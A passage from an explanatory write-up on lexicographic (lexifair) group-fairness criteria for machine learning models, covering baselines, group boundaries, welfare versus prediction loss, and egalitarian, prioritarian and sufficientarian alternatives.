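Alvin Roth showed in 1979 that no solution can satisfy all four conditions when there are more than two groups. Maximising the smallest relative improvement can also leave ties or select a dominated model. The paper therefore applies leximin to the relative improvements, following a 1983 result by Haruo Imai that weakens the last condition and adds another. The paper doesn't give an efficient algorithm for this refinement, but in principle a developer could use the lexifair algorithms, because one minus a group's relative improvement is its loss, shifted and rescaled.

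The lexicographic refinement is sometimes unnecessary. If every group's loss is strictly convex in the model's parameters, only one model maximises the smallest relative improvement, and only one minimises the largest raw loss. For example, linear regression with squared loss and no redundant features has exactly one minimax model, so that model is also the lexifair one. The later levels can then matter only if the developer allows the largest loss to exceed its minimum.

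If the baseline belongs to the model class, maximin relative improvement leaves no group worse off than under the baseline. The baseline gives every group a relative improvement of zero, so the best achievable minimum is at least zero. Minimax regret can leave a group worse off, as happened in an experiment that used linear models to predict full-time workers' incomes, on a logarithmic scale, from the 2018 American Community Survey. In North Dakota, age could reduce the prediction error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimax regret gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement and white workers −74%, so white workers would have been better off if the model had predicted the average income for everyone. Maximin relative improvement gave both groups 57%.

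Large differences in predictability were common. In 26% of 400 combinations of state, feature and grouping by race or sex, one group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's. Adding features reduced the North Dakota gap, but with all four features the possible improvement was still about three times as large for non-white workers. The experiments compare only two groups at a time, so they do not test the leximin refinement. They also measure success by relative improvement, which the new method equalises by design for two groups, so they show that the choice of criterion matters but not that relative improvement is the right one.

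The measure also depends on the baseline. If the hospital's baseline loss for group 2 were 0.18 instead of 0.45, Y would give that group only 23% of its possible gain, and Z would become the best choice. The paper recommends a simple baseline fixed in advance, such as the average outcome, and advises against using a model that already balances the groups' interests as the baseline. The measure is harder to estimate when a group has little to gain, because dividing by a small possible gain magnifies sampling errors.

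A more basic problem is that the lowest achievable loss depends on the data and the model class. If a hospital has recorded too little about group 1 to predict its outcomes well, measuring relative improvement means treating that error as unavoidable. Raw loss still shows the disadvantage, though training on the same data can't remove it.

### Group size and group boundaries

Hammond's theorem is about individuals, for whom anonymity is easy to accept. Anonymity is harder to accept for groups of very different sizes, because a small gain for a few people can then outweigh a larger loss for many. A developer who objects to this can stop after the first few levels and choose among the remaining models by average loss.

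The choice of groups can also change which model is lexifair. Suppose the lender merges groups 1 and 3, which make up 70% and 10% of the population. Under P, their losses of 0.05 and 0.40 average to about 0.09, weighted by group size, and group 2's loss of 0.20 becomes the largest. No model gives group 2 a lower loss, so P is now lexifair instead of R. Group 3's members still have an average loss of 0.40 under P, but the merged group's average hides it.

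Dividing a group into smaller ones never lowers the minimax value. The original group's loss is a weighted average of its parts' losses, so at least one part has a loss as high as the whole. A developer can therefore make a model's largest group loss look better by using broader groups, so results for different sets of groups are not directly comparable.

If the developer doesn't randomise between models, splitting a group can change which model is lexifair even when the split reveals no new differences. For example, two models might have losses of (0.30, 0.10, 0.20) and (0.10, 0.30, 0.15) on three groups. Both have a largest loss of 0.30, but the second model is lexifair because its second-largest loss is 0.15 instead of 0.20. If the developer divides the second group into two halves with identical losses, the second model has two losses of 0.30, so the first model becomes lexifair.

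Randomising removes this problem. An even mixture of the two models has losses of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.175, and it is lexifair with or without the split. In general, a randomised model that is lexifair on a fixed sample stays lexifair when a group is split into identical copies, because lowering any group's loss below its lexifair value still raises the loss of another group that is at least as badly off. By contrast, splitting a group in two doubles its weight in an unweighted average of group losses.

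If every person is a separate group and the developer uses zero-one loss without randomising, each model's sorted list of group errors consists of ones followed by zeros. The lexifair model is then the one with the fewest errors, just as it would be if everyone belonged to a single group. Minorities get special protection only when groups are larger than one person and smaller than the whole population. The developer has to decide which groups deserve that protection, and the axioms don't help.

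### When a low loss is not a good outcome

The axioms concern how well off people are, while a group loss measures how accurately a model predicts their outcomes. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 80 people in the first group and 50 in the second would repay. A model wrongly rejects 10 of the 80 and makes no other mistakes. The group losses are 0.10 and 0, so lexifairness gives priority to the first group. But 70% of the first group get loans, compared with 50% of the second, so someone concerned about access to credit might give priority to the second group.

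*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* distinguishes a model's prediction from the decision rule that uses it, such as a cut-off above which a bank approves a loan. People experience the decision, and different mistakes can affect them differently. The thesis cites an investigation of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, in which ProPublica found that Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly classified as high-risk. An error rate that counts false alarms and missed cases equally can hide this difference.

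A developer can respond by replacing the loss with a better measure of harm. If missing a disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the measure can give it ten times the weight. The developer can also assign a value to each combination of decision and outcome, so that a correct rejection doesn't automatically count as harmless. The definition of lexifairness and the argument for top-j sums work for any group average of such a measure. Choosing the values is difficult because they determine which group counts as worst off, so they must be comparable across groups.

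### Other ways to share out losses

Even with a good measure of welfare, putting the worst-off group first is only one of several possible principles. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* connects fairness criteria to philosophical theories in order to reveal the value judgements they contain. Three common alternatives to leximin are:

- *Egalitarian* rules reduce the gaps between groups. In their purest form they permit levelling down.
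- *Prioritarian* rules give more weight to improvements for worse-off groups, but a large enough gain for a better-off group can still outweigh them.
- *Sufficientarian* rules try to bring every group up to an acceptable level and give no special priority to groups that have reached it.

Each principle can take many mathematical forms. The table applies one or two simple versions to the lender's four models, without randomising:

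| Rule | What the lender minimises | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Gap between the largest and smallest group losses | E |
| Prioritarian, weaker priority | Sum of the group losses raised to the power 1.5 | P |
| Prioritarian, stronger priority | Sum of the squared group losses | R |
| Sufficientarian | Number of groups with a loss above 0.30 | Q or R |
| Lexifairness | Sorted group losses, in order | R |

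Q and R tie under the sufficientarian rule because both keep every loss at or below 0.30. The lender could break the tie by comparing their average losses.

With an exponent of 1, the prioritarian rule minimises the sum of the group losses, and as the exponent grows, its ranking approaches the lexifair order. Someone must therefore choose and defend the strength of the priority, just as a sufficientarian rule requires someone to choose and defend an acceptable level of loss. Lexifairness needs no such number, but only because it fixes the priority at its maximum.
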